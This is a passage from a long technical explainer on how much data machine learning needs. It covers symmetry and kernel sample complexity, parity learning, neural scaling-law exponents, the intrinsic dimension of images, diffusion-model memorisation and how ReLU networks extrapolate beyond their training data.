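Some tasks have the same answer after a transformation of the input. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a left-right reflection, so one labelled photograph provides two training examples. These transformations form a group. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) shows that, for kernel methods, building in invariance to a finite group can multiply the effective number of examples by up to the size of the group, and that no method gains more under the paper's assumptions.

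Whether this matters depends on the size of the group. A 784-pixel image has only 784 wrap-around shifts, so invariance to them barely reduces a requirement of 10^394 examples. Invariance to reordering can help far more. Suppose the input is a list of 100 exam marks, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the label does not depend on their order. Learning an arbitrary 1-Lipschitz function to within 0.1 everywhere takes 5^100 exact examples, about 8 × 10^69, one for each cell with sides of 0.2. If order is irrelevant, cells differ only in how many marks fall in each of the five ranges. There are 4,598,126 possible sets of counts, so that many well-chosen examples are enough.

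The symmetry reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 10^63. This is less than the size of the group, which has 100! members, or about 10^158, because many of them make no difference: swapping two marks in the same range leaves the cell unchanged. This fits Bietti and colleagues' result that the gain grows with the number of examples and reaches the size of the group only in the limit. Halving the error to 0.05 takes ten ranges and 4 × 10^12 examples, compared with 10^100 without the symmetry.

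In *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023), Tahmasebi and Jegelka extend the theory to continuous groups, such as rotations, which have infinitely many members, and to inputs on any smooth closed surface. A continuous symmetry lowers the dimension in the convergence rate. For example, it takes 30 numbers to describe ten particles in space, but ignoring rotations of the whole arrangement removes three dimensions and leaves 27.

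Here too the designer has to know the structure in advance. The learner can use a symmetry by sorting the marks, averaging its predictions over the transformed inputs, or training on transformed copies. More data will not correct a wrong assumption about the symmetry. For example, a digit recogniser that ignores half-turns cannot tell a 6 from a 9.

### Fixed kernels and learned features

A kernel method adds up bumps that measure how similar a new input is to each training example, and the designer fixes this similarity measure before training. Many standard kernels are rotation-invariant, so rotating all the inputs together leaves the similarities unchanged. Such a kernel treats all directions in the input space alike, so it needs many training examples even when only a few directions matter.

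Suppose that inputs have 1,000 coordinates and are spread evenly over a sphere, scaled so that each coordinate has variance 1. Let u be the input's coordinate along an unknown direction w, and let the label be u³. The label is the sum of a linear part, 2.994u, which accounts for about 60 per cent of its variance, and a purely cubic part, u³ − 2.994u. The linear part is easy to learn. But the cubic part belongs to a space of purely cubic functions with 167,166,000 dimensions, and a rotation-invariant kernel does equally well on average whichever way w points.

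With n examples, a kernel method's prediction is a weighted sum of n functions, so it lies in a space of at most n dimensions. If w is equally likely to point in any direction, that space can explain on average at most n/167,166,000 of the remainder's variance. A million examples therefore leave more than 99 per cent of the remainder's variance unexplained, which is nearly 40 per cent of the variance of u³.

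This is an instance of a general rule. Song Mei and colleagues, as described by Bietti and colleagues, showed that ordinary kernels need about d^k examples to learn polynomials of degree k in d dimensions. Building in a symmetry reduces this to d^(k−α), where α depends on the symmetry group. For wrap-around shifts, α is 1, which reduces the number of examples by a factor of d.

A learner that can find w does much better. It can estimate w, for example, by simply multiplying each input by its label and averaging the results. The average points along w because inputs with a large u have large labels with the same sign as u. With 100,000 examples, the random error in the average is about an eighth of its length. The learner can then project every input onto the estimated direction and fit an ordinary curve to the labels, which leaves about 3 per cent of the variance unexplained. The kernel left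 40 per cent unexplained with ten times as much data.

This is a basic form of feature learning. In a two-layer network whose outputs start near zero, the first training step changes each neuron's weights by roughly a multiple of the same average, so the network learns from the data to respond to w, the relevant direction, before it fits the curve. Networks in the infinite-width limit that Favero analysed cannot do this because their similarity measure stays fixed during training.

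### Enough examples, but no way to use them

The averaging trick fails if the label is u³ − 2.994u. This label is uncorrelated with u, so the average of input times label is zero apart from noise. The only unknowns are still the direction w, which takes about 1,000 numbers to specify, and a curve in one variable, so a few thousand exact examples would in general be enough to determine them. But a randomly initialised neuron is almost perpendicular to w, with an overlap of about 0.03. For a cubic target, the part of the neuron's gradient that depends on w is proportional to the square of this overlap, so training starts with very little signal.

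The standard extreme case is parity on an unknown subset. The input is a random string of 100 bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones at certain positions is even. There are 2^100 possible subsets, but each example rules out about half of the remaining ones, so a little over 100 examples identify the right one. Each example is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so Gaussian elimination finds the subset in a fraction of a second.

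Parity does not require a large network either. A tree of two-input parts computes it, so parity is one of the compositional functions described above. Poggio and colleagues write that a deep network can represent parity with exponentially fewer neurons than a shallow one, but this is not true for ReLU networks. Parity depends only on the number of ones, so a single layer of about 100 ReLUs can compute it as a zigzag function of that number.

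Gradient training still fails. With squared error, the labels affect a weight's gradient only through the average of the label times g, a function of the input that depends on the network and not on the task. The 2^100 possible parity functions are mutually uncorrelated, so the squares of their correlations with g add up to at most the average of g². For a typical subset the correlation is therefore only about 2^(-50), or 10^-15. An average over n examples has a random error of about 1/√n, so this correlation is detectable only when n approaches 2^100, or 10^30. With fewer examples, the gradient looks almost the same as it would with random labels.

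If the learner knows that only three of 1,000 bits matter, there are just 166 million candidate subsets, and the typical correlation rises to about 10^-4, which is large enough to detect with a large training set. With 100 bits and a tenth of the labels wrong, a few hundred examples still single out one of the 2^100 subsets, but Gaussian elimination no longer finds it. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that no fast method can find the subset from such noisy labels.

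Nakada and Imaizumi assume that training finds the network with the lowest training error, which they acknowledge is not straightforward. Schmidt-Hieber's network achieves the stated rate if and only if training comes close to that lowest error. So these theorems about networks concern what the examples contain, and don't show that training will succeed. The kernel results avoid this problem because fitting a kernel method only requires solving linear equations, which a computer can do reliably.

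### Do networks beat the curse or avoid it?

Mathematicians usually measure the advantage of neural networks by counting the adjustable numbers needed for a given accuracy. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, object to this measure. They give an extreme example from earlier work, a formula built from cosines and a rounding step that can approximate every continuous function on an interval as closely as you like with only three adjustable numbers. But those numbers need enormous precision, because their digits contain the information about the function. Mao and Xu therefore count the bits needed to store the numbers.

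A method with B bits can distinguish at most 2^B functions, so its accuracy is limited by how many functions are needed to approximate every member of the class. For functions with r bounded derivatives in d dimensions, the smallest error any method can reach is about B^(-r/d), and polynomials achieve this up to a logarithmic factor.

Deep ReLU networks appear to do better by number of weights, since N weights can give an error of N^(-2r/d), twice the classical exponent. But in the construction that Mao and Xu examine, small changes in the weights change the output greatly. Each weight needs on the order of N² bits to keep the error under control, or N³ in all. For the same error, where a polynomial needs a million bits, their bound for the network is a billion. They note that a better construction might need fewer bits, though it could not get below the limit.

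Mao and Xu make a similar argument about results in which the error does not depend on dimension. The best-known result concerns Barron functions, which are averages of single neurons. A shallow network of N weights approximates them with an error of at most about 1/√N in any dimension. But specifying a Barron function to a given accuracy takes about as many bits as specifying a function with (d + 3)/2 derivatives, which is about 51 derivatives at d = 100. They conclude that the favourable rate comes from the small size of the class, not from the network.

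This is right about arbitrary functions and consistent with the worst-case bounds, which apply to every kind of network. But it does not make networks equivalent to classical methods. The size of a function class limits how well any method can do, but classes of the same size can contain different functions, and methods differ in the classes on which they reach the limit. For example, the absolute value of a weighted sum of 100 inputs has a kink, so it lacks a second derivative, yet two neurons represent it exactly. Schmidt-Hieber compared networks with wavelets on the same compositional functions, and only the networks reached the best rate.

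A method that avoids exponential dependence on d can also need a very large network to reduce its error. *Sparse-Aware Neural Networks for Nonlinear Functionals* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose input is itself a function, such as an image viewed as brightness over a plane. It assumes that a few elements from a known dictionary of basic shapes describe each input well. The dimension of the input's domain, which is two for an image, then affects the error bound only through log log K, where K is the number of weights. But the bound falls only as a power of log K. If that power is one, halving the bound means squaring the number of weights, for example from a million to a trillion.

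The number of bits or weights needed to describe a function is not the number of examples needed to learn it, but the two are closely related. *Geometric Stability and Sample Complexity for Compositional Function Priors* (Hammond, 2026) bounds a learner's squared error by a constant times δ² + B/n, where n is the number of examples and B is roughly the number of bits needed to describe any function in the class to accuracy δ. About B/δ² examples are therefore enough to bring the squared error down to the order of δ². Describing an arbitrary Lipschitz function of 100 inputs to accuracy δ = 0.1 takes about 10^100 bits, which gives about 10^102 examples, the same as Stone's formula.

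Hammond applies this bound to functions that first reduce d inputs to k numbers, by a linear map plus a small curved correction, and then apply any smooth function to those k numbers. The bound on the squared error is the sum of three terms. The linear map has kd unknown entries and adds about kd × ln(n)/n. The function of k numbers adds Stone's rate with k in place of d. The correction adds Stone's rate in all d dimensions, multiplied by a power of the correction's size. With k = 1, d = 1,000 and no correction, the first term falls to 0.01 at about 1.4 million examples, whereas a rotation-invariant kernel needs 167 million for a cubic.

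The correction is small when the data lie close to a gently curved k-dimensional surface and the label depends only on the nearest point of that surface. Hammond covers the surface with patches and fits a separate function on each. The number of patches can contain the factor (D/ρ)^(d−k), where D is the surface's diameter and ρ is its reach, which is small if the surface bends sharply or passes close to itself. With D/ρ = 10, d = 100 and k = 5, the factor is 10^95. Hammond notes that the factor is unavoidable in general, since a surface coiled through the space can have that many sheets. The exponential cost then returns, as it did for the thread in the room. The learner in the proof also chooses from an enormous list of candidate functions, and Hammond calls it "a device of proof rather than an algorithm".

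Hammond's last result concerns a learner that assumes the wrong structure. The data lie in a thin band around an arc of a circle, and the label is the position along the arc. One learner assumes that the label depends on the angle, and its error falls at the one-dimensional rate. The other assumes that the label depends on a nearly straight-line measurement of the input. Some of its error remains however much data it gets, unless the correction it allows to the straight line is at least proportional to the circle's curvature.

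## Do trained networks pay an exponential cost in practice?

A theorem can give the number of examples a task would need if it had a certain structure, but it cannot show that recognising photographs or predicting text has that structure. To find out, researchers train the same kind of model on larger and larger datasets and record how quickly its error falls.

A learning curve plots error against the number of training examples, n. Many measured curves follow a power law, with error proportional to n^(-b), so halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data.

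If the learner knows only that the target function is Lipschitz, Stone's rate for the squared error gives b = 2/(2+d), which is close to 2/d when d is large. With d equal to the number of pixels, b is about 0.0025 for MNIST. Ten times as many training images would lower the error by 0.6 per cent, so the learning curve would look flat. Halving the error would take about 10^118 times as many images for MNIST and about 10^463 times as many for CIFAR, where each image has 3,072 numbers.

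### The early measurements

Kernel methods are a good test for the curse of dimensionality because they rely on training examples close to the new input. Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019), in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*, trained two common kernels to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST and to separate two groups of five classes in CIFAR-10. Test error fell as about n^-0.4 on MNIST and n^-0.1 on CIFAR-10, where n is the number of training examples. The exponents were essentially the same for both kernels, and for predicting a number or a category.

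Two years earlier, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu had measured how the error of deep networks changes with the amount of training data, using roughly 50 years of GPU time. They trained on random subsets of a large dataset, roughly doubling the size at each step, and searched for the best network size each time. The networks are now outdated, and the text models among them were recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced, but the measurements are still among the broadest of their kind.

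| Task | Learner | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, 784 pixels | Any | 0.0025 | 10^118 times |
| MNIST, odd or even | Kernels | 0.4 | 6 times |
| CIFAR-10, two groups | Kernels | 0.1 | 1,000 times |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Deep networks | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Deep networks | 0.299 | 10 times |
| German–English translation | Deep networks | 0.128 | 220 times |
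| Predicting the next character | Deep networks | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | Deep networks | 0.066 | 36,000 times |

These exponents rule out the possibility that the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. An ImageNet photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, so the worst-case exponent would be about 0.000013. The measured exponent is more than 20,000 times larger.

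Some tasks still need a lot more data to reduce error. The speech dataset had 11,940 hours of recordings, and at the measured rate, halving the character error would take about 120,000 hours. The translation dataset had 4.5 million sentence pairs, and halving the translation error would take about a billion.

Better networks lowered the error by a constant factor at every dataset size but did not improve the exponents. When Hestness and colleagues compared recurrent networks of two depths with a quite different recurrent design on next-word prediction, the exponents agreed to within about 1 per cent. They also found that the power law begins only once there is enough data. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the ImageNet networks did no better than guessing.

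### Error that no amount of data removes

The last rows of the table are misleading. Nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, so some of the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, would remain however much text a model had read. The curve is better described as a constant plus a term that falls as n^(-b).

Leaving the floor out of a power-law fit makes learning look slower than it is. Suppose the loss consists of a floor of 3 and a reducible part that starts at 3 and falls with an exponent of 0.5. After 100 times as much data, the reducible part is 0.3 and the total has fallen from 6 to 3.3. A pure power law fitted to those two totals would have an exponent of 0.13.

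*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found that leaving the irreducible loss out of the fit can easily understate the real exponent by more than a factor of two. When the fit included it, small transformers trained on web text had a data exponent of about 0.5, so quadrupling the text halves the reducible loss.

The 0.5 and the 0.066 do not measure quite the same thing, however. Barkeshli and colleagues kept the model size fixed while they added data, so their floor also includes whatever a model of that size is too small to learn. Hestness and colleagues let the networks grow. In their translation experiments, two networks of fixed size had exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 above their own floors, while the best network at each dataset size gave an exponent of 0.128 with no floor. The curve for growing networks is the relevant one for a developer who keeps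 enlarging the model, and its floor is unknown.

One way round the problem is to make data for which the lowest possible loss is known. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three image generators, one each for photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, using a type of model that gives the exact probability of any image. They then drew new labelled images from the generators, for which they could calculate the best possible prediction and therefore how much of a classifier's loss was reducible.

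The reducible loss kept shrinking after the total loss had flattened, but the reported rates are hard to reconcile. The fitted exponents for five architectures ranged from 0.030 to 0.135, with 0.039 for a 50-layer ResNet. An 18-layer ResNet cut its reducible loss from 0.160 with 100 images to 0.026 with 40,000, which implies an exponent of about 0.3. Depth alone is unlikely to explain this eightfold difference. A vision transformer trained from scratch barely improved over the same range.

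Khorasani and colleagues report even smaller exponents, from 0.003 to 0.027 for four of the five architectures, on images generated from a small-format version of ImageNet. Their largest training sets had 45,000 images for up to 1,000 classes, or as few as 45 per class. That is close to the 25 per class below which the 2017 networks did no better than chance, so these exponents may describe the flat start of the learning curve.

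Accuracy has continued to improve on much larger datasets. *TuringViT* (2026) trained an image model on 20 million, 100 million and 850 million pairs of images and captions, and tested it on six sets of images from tasks it had not been trained for. Accuracy rose with each increase in data, and the gains followed a power law with no sign of levelling off, though three points cannot establish the shape of a curve. Every model also made ten passes through its dataset, so the one with 42 times as much data had 42 times as much training.

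### Measuring the intrinsic dimension of images

If the number of pixels does not set the exponent, the intrinsic dimension might. It is usually estimated from the distances between neighbouring data points. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r^d, so the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour grows as k^(1/d). On a flat sheet, a point's twentieth-nearest neighbour is about 2.6 times as far away as its third-nearest, while in 43 dimensions it is less than 5 per cent further away. Estimators calculate d from such ratios.

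Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this method to standard image datasets. Using 3 to 20 neighbours, they estimated 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. To check the method, they generated images of one dog breed from a network with only ten adjustable inputs, and the estimates settled near ten.

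Pope and colleagues used the same generator to test whether dimension affects learning, by training a classifier to tell generated images of basenjis from those of beagles. Each time they raised the number of free inputs to the generator, from 16 to 32, 64 and then 128, the classifier needed more images to reach a given error. Enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels across, with the free inputs fixed at 128, made almost no difference. This second test was easy to pass, because the enlargement only copied pixels and added no new variation. Real datasets with higher estimated dimension were mostly harder to learn, though the order sometimes changed when there were few examples, and Pope and colleagues conclude that dimension is one influence among several.

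Estimates of intrinsic dimension can be too low or too high, so the exact numbers are hard to trust. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that neighbour-based estimates are too low in high dimension, and that the shortfall grows sharply with the true dimension. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) points out that noise makes them too high when the distance between neighbours is about the size of the noise. For example, at the scale of the noise, photographs with independent noise in every pixel vary in as many directions as they have pixels, so their intrinsic dimension is low only at coarser scales.

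Schulte and Rügamer also object to estimates of intrinsic dimension made inside trained networks. Nearly every layer is a Lipschitz function, which cannot increase the dimension of the data, yet published estimates usually rise through the early layers. The estimates must therefore be measuring something other than intrinsic dimension, so even comparisons between layers are unreliable.

### Does intrinsic dimension explain the exponents?

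Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, link the exponent to the dimension. With n examples spread over a d-dimensional surface, the distance between neighbours shrinks as n^(-1/d). A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the gap between a smooth function and a linear piece grows with the square of the piece's width. The loss is the square of this gap, so it scales with the fourth power of the width and falls as n^(-4/d). This is the rate for functions of smoothness 2 with exact labels.

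The formula fits artificial data well. Bahri and colleagues trained networks to imitate another network that labeled random inputs with a chosen number of dimensions, and the exponents closely matched 4/d. They call the relation "less clear" for real image collections. A rough comparison for three collections, using the figures above, shows why.

| Data | Learner | Exponent b | Dimension implied by 4/b | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
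|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Kernels | 0.4 | 10 | 7 to 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Kernels | 0.1 | 40 | 13 to 35 |
| ImageNet | Deep networks | 0.35 | 11 | 26 to 43 |

The upper estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from Spigler and colleagues, who measured how quickly the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as the dataset grows. The ImageNet exponent is for cross-entropy loss, which the formula applies to, not the error rate.

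The images' low intrinsic dimension largely explains how kernels can learn from them despite their many pixels. If the dimension were the number of pixels, Spigler and colleagues' theory would require the function that labels the images to have more than 150 derivatives on either dataset. With the intrinsic dimensions of 15 and 35, the theory requires only two or three. The number of samples the kernels need may therefore still grow exponentially with dimension, but with only a few dozen dimensions, that number is manageable.

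Deep networks on ImageNet do not fit the pattern. ImageNet has the highest estimated dimension of the three datasets, and the formula predicts an exponent of 0.09 to 0.15, less than half the measured one. If the dimension is underestimated, correcting it would lower the predicted exponent and widen the gap.

A likely reason is that 4/d is a minimum for the exponent. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020), which derived the same formula for network size, tested a function that adds up three functions of three variables each. The inputs had an intrinsic dimension of about nine, but the exponent was the one for a three-dimensional task, since the network could learn each part separately. Error on tasks built from small parts can fall faster than the dimension of their inputs would suggest, as the theorems on structure predict.

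The exponent seems to depend more on the inputs than on the labels. Bahri and colleagues found that merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into a few broad categories did not change the exponent, but adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images changed it strongly.

For text, the formula gives anywhere from four to 53 dimensions, depending on the exponent and the version of the formula. Sharma and Kaplan used 4/b with a published language-model exponent of 0.076, which implies 53 dimensions, but they measured more than 90 inside GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. For one continuous passage of text, they measured about seven. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses 2/b, which gives 26 for the same exponent, and describes such values as order-of-magnitude estimates. With Barkeshli and colleagues' exponent of 0.5, 4/b gives eight and 2/b gives four.

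The loss can follow a power law even when the data do not lie on a surface. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on random walks over a randomly wired network of 8,000 points, where the task is to learn a table of next-step probabilities. The loss still followed a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75, but converting that exponent into a dimension would be meaningless. When they replaced real text with text from progressively simpler language models, down to a table of word pairs, the data exponent stayed near 0.5. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still lists the origin of the exponents as an open question.

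### Diffusion models and memorisation

Classifiers output one label, so a low error might reflect an easy task. Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, have a harder task. Their denoiser takes in and returns a whole image, so it has to learn a function with thousands of inputs and outputs.

The denoiser that fits the training set perfectly memorises it, steering every starting point back to a training image, and can produce nothing new. The training data alone therefore do not determine a useful denoiser.

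Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, split photographs of faces into two sets with no images in common and trained a denoiser on each. With few images, each network reproduced its own training set. With 100,000 images each, the two networks turned the same starting noise into nearly the same new face, which was in neither set. Each image had 80 by 80 pixels, so the denoisers had 6,400 inputs. If the number of images needed grew exponentially with the number of pixels, networks trained on 100,000 each could have differed almost everywhere.

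Agreement shows that the result no longer depends on which photographs the network was trained on. It doesn't show that the result is right, because two networks of the same design can make the same mistake. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also tested for shared mistakes. Their networks tended to represent images with wave patterns that follow the contours of the picture, even when trained on artificial images for which such patterns are a poor choice. On artificial images for which these patterns are known to be best, the denoising was close to optimal. The small number of photographs was enough partly because the network's design suits photographs.

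Favero found that image and text diffusion models learn to generate good new samples before they begin to memorise, and that the time before memorisation grows in proportion to the size of the training set. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found the same proportional growth, while the time needed to produce good images stayed constant. With more data, a developer therefore has longer to stop training after the model produces good images and before it memorises. Both results explain how a network large enough to memorise its data can avoid doing so, but neither shows how the number of images needed grows with the complexity of the images.

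### An exponential in accuracy

When loss follows a power law with a small exponent, reducing it takes large increases in resources, even if the exponent has nothing to do with dimension. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that for many language models, multiplying computing power by a large factor reduces loss only modestly, and that a measured slope may not hold outside the range where it was measured.

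The best-known evidence of this kind concerns CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that learns to match images with captions. Such models can sort images into categories without further training on them, which is called zero-shot classification. To test how much this ability depends on having seen the category in training, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often about 4,000 concepts appeared in five training datasets, the largest with some 400 million image-caption pairs. They then compared the counts with the accuracy of 34 models. Accuracy on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its frequency, so each further gain of the same number of percentage points took several times as many examples as the last.

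Here the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the accuracy gained, while the dimension of the images stays fixed, whereas the curse of dimensionality is exponential growth with dimension at a fixed accuracy. The first kind of growth can come from rare items alone, without any geometry. In English, for example, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the hundredth most common word is about ten times as frequent as the thousandth. If a language had 100,000 words that followed this rule exactly, the 100 most common would make up 43 per cent of the language's text, the 1,000 most common 62 per cent and the 10,000 most common 81 per cent. A reader who learned words by meeting them would need about ten times as much text for each extra 19 percentage points of coverage.

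Accuracy that grows with the logarithm of the dataset size is also hard to tell from error that falls as a power law. If the error starts at 50 per cent and falls with an exponent of 0.1, three successive tenfold increases in data add about 10, 8 and 6.5 points of accuracy. With noisy measurements, these gains could easily look equal. The same ambiguity arose years earlier, when Hestness and colleagues measured power laws and found it curious that a 2017 study of image classification had described its gains as logarithmic. The logarithmic description must fail eventually, since accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent.

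A model that had to see every combination of concepts would face something closer to the curse of dimensionality, because the number of examples it needed would grow rapidly with the number of objects in a picture. Four thousand concepts form about 8 million pairs and more than 10 billion triples. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP models on images of objects that never appeared together in the training data. The frequencies of the individual objects were enough to predict how well the models did. A rare object still lowered performance, but the models did not need examples of each combination.

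## How do networks behave on inputs unlike their training data?

Test accuracy and learning curves measure performance on inputs from the same source as the training data. In high dimensions, almost all such inputs lie outside the convex hull of the training data, as every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image did in pixel space, yet networks still label most of them correctly. A network trained on photographs of dogs is more likely to mislabel a pencil sketch of a dog than a new photograph. Both images lie outside the hull, so hull membership can't be used to tell which one the network is more likely to get wrong.

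The new photograph comes from the same distribution as the training set, but the sketch does not. Researchers call the sketch an out-of-distribution input and the change from photographs to sketches a distribution shift.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) measures the size of a shift by training a simple classifier to tell the training inputs from the new ones. The score is 0.5 if both come from the same distribution, since the classifier can only guess, and approaches 1 as they become easier to tell apart. New samples from the training distribution therefore score about 0.5 in any number of dimensions, however far they lie outside the convex hull of the training data. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not measure how difficult the new inputs are for a network. A test set of only black cats is easy to tell from a mixed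 collection of animals, but a network trained on the mixture would probably do well on it.

### Straight lines beyond the data

For a ReLU network, the simplest way to leave the training data is to move outwards in a fixed direction. Suppose a network with one input has to learn x² from examples between −1 and 1. Write r(z) for a ReLU, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Four of them give a reasonable fit:

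f(x) = ½r(x) + r(x − ½) + ½r(−x) + r(−x − ½).

This function equals x² at −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1, and differs from x² by at most 1/16 between those points. Its slope changes only at −½, 0 and ½, so for every x above ½ it is the line 1.5x − 0.5.

More neurons would improve the fit between −1 and 1. But if all the bends are inside that range, the slope at the edge can only approach 2, the slope of x² at 1, so the predictions to the right approach 2x − 1.

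| x | x² | Four ReLUs | Limit with many ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 7 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | 14.5 | 19 |

A ReLU network could also bend at 2, 3 and so on, and follow x² much further, but no training example shows where those bends should go. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed that gradient training generally does not add them. It proved that, for very wide two-layer networks, the slope along any ray from the origin approaches a constant, and the remaining deviation shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin.

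They then tested ordinary networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 neurons per layer, on inputs of one, two or eight dimensions. The training inputs filled a cube or covered a sphere around the origin. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of task and settings, they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded about 100 predictions along each one beyond the edge of the training data, and fitted a straight line to those predictions. More than 96 per cent of the lines had an R² above 0.99, meaning they accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation. This threshold is strict enough to exclude a parabola, which would score about 0.96 if sampled in the same way from the edge of the range −1 to 1.

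The networks therefore failed on targets that curve along rays, including quadratics, cosines and square roots. Xu and colleagues had trained them on inputs between −1 and 1 (or −0.5 and 0.5) and tested them on ranges reaching 2, 5 and 10. With suitable settings, the networks succeeded on the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, which has a kink at zero but is straight along every ray. They also succeeded on linear functions under a wide range of settings, even far outside the hull.

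How well the networks extrapolated linear functions depended on which directions the training data covered. When Xu and colleagues held one coordinate fixed, or allowed some coordinates to take only positive values, the errors outside the training range became much larger. They also proved that a very wide ReLU network in 100 dimensions can learn a linear function exactly from 200 examples, provided the examples point both ways along each of 100 perpendicular directions. That is about twice as many examples as a learner needs if it knows that the function is affine. The function f above shows why the examples must point both ways. One pair of neurons handles positive inputs and another pair handles negative ones, so the slope on one side does not determine the slope on the other.

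The straight line comes from the ReLU, not the data. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks whose neurons square their input could extrapolate quadratics, but four-layer ones could not, because stacking squares produces higher powers. Even with the same training examples, the network's design determines how the function continues beyond them.

A designer can help a neural network extrapolate by building a task's nonlinear steps into its architecture, so that it has to learn only the linear ones. In a road network, the Bellman–Ford algorithm finds shortest distances by repeating one step at every junction. It adds each neighbour's current distance to the length of the connecting road and keeps the smallest total. Xu and colleagues built the minimum, which is nonlinear, into a neural network that passes numbers between neighbouring points, so the trainable parts had to learn only the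 addition, which is linear. Trained on graphs of 20 to 40 points with edges of length 1 to 5, it predicted well on graphs of 50 to 70 points with edges of up to 10. A version that summed over neighbours, and so had to learn the minimum from examples, did not.

### Drift towards a constant guess

Unlike prices and distances, pixel brightness has a maximum, so a photograph cannot move far outwards along a ray. It can still differ from the training data through, for example, blur, rotation or a change of artistic style. Kang and colleagues found that as images and texts shift further from the training data, a network's predictions tend to become more alike, and often approach the best guess it could make without seeing the input.

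That guess depends on what training penalises. For a classifier trained in the usual way on ten equally common classes, it is a probability of 10 per cent for each class. For a network that predicts a person's age along with a margin of error, it is roughly the average age in the training set, with a wide margin.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with three measures of training error, using convolutional networks for images and a small transformer for text. For example, they trained models on product photographs of household objects and tested them on clip art and paintings, trained on skin images from some countries and tested on images from others, and trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on sketches. As the shift score rose, the average distance between the predictions and the constant guess fell, and the pattern was similar for all three measures of error.

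The test on Amazon reviews is weaker than the others. To enlarge the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the model had misclassified. Models tend to be less confident about examples they get wrong, so predictions on these reviews would probably be closer to the constant guess even without a shift.

Kang and colleagues explain the drift by how signals pass through the layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds a constant, called a bias. Training makes the weights respond strongly to the few directions in which the training data vary. The features of a shifted input lie partly outside those directions, so they shrink from layer to layer, and the biases then determine most of the output. When Kang and colleagues set the input to a late layer to zero, the network's output was close to the best constant guess.

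For example, suppose that 10 per cent of the skin images in a training set show a disease, and that the network's score is a bias of −2.2 plus a signal from the image. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts the score to a probability. A clear case with a signal of 6 gets a probability of 98 per cent. With no signal, the probability is 10 per cent, the rate of the disease in the training set. If a different camera shrinks the clear case's signal to 0.6, its probability drops to 17 per cent, so the network misses the disease and gives an answer like that for an ordinary healthy patient.

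This drift is consistent with the straight lines along rays. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so the size of the output depends on both the length of the input and its direction. Moving along a ray changes only the length, while rotating a digit changes the direction and leaves the length almost the same.

Some shifts instead move predictions away from the constant guess. This happened when Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits specifically to fool the network, and the features grew as well. Similarly, a network trained to predict age from photographs of faces gave higher ages as speckled noise increased. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A shift can therefore produce confident mistakes if it resembles something the network responds to.

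Where the drift occurs, a developer can make the constant guess safe. Kang and colleagues set up a task with a reward of 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so the best constant answer is to decline. They trained a network to predict the reward of each option. As they added noise to the images, it declined more often, and it scored higher than a standard classifier. But the standard classifier was a weak baseline, because it always gave its most probable class, when with these rewards it should answer only if it is more than 80 per cent confident.

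### Longer numbers than in training

Language models have a similar problem with numbers longer than those in their training data. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) measured exact accuracy on addition against the length of the numbers. All the models were nearly perfect up to the longest numbers in their training data, and accuracy collapsed beyond that length. Six remedies from earlier research extended the range, some by a lot, but accuracy still collapsed suddenly with each of them.

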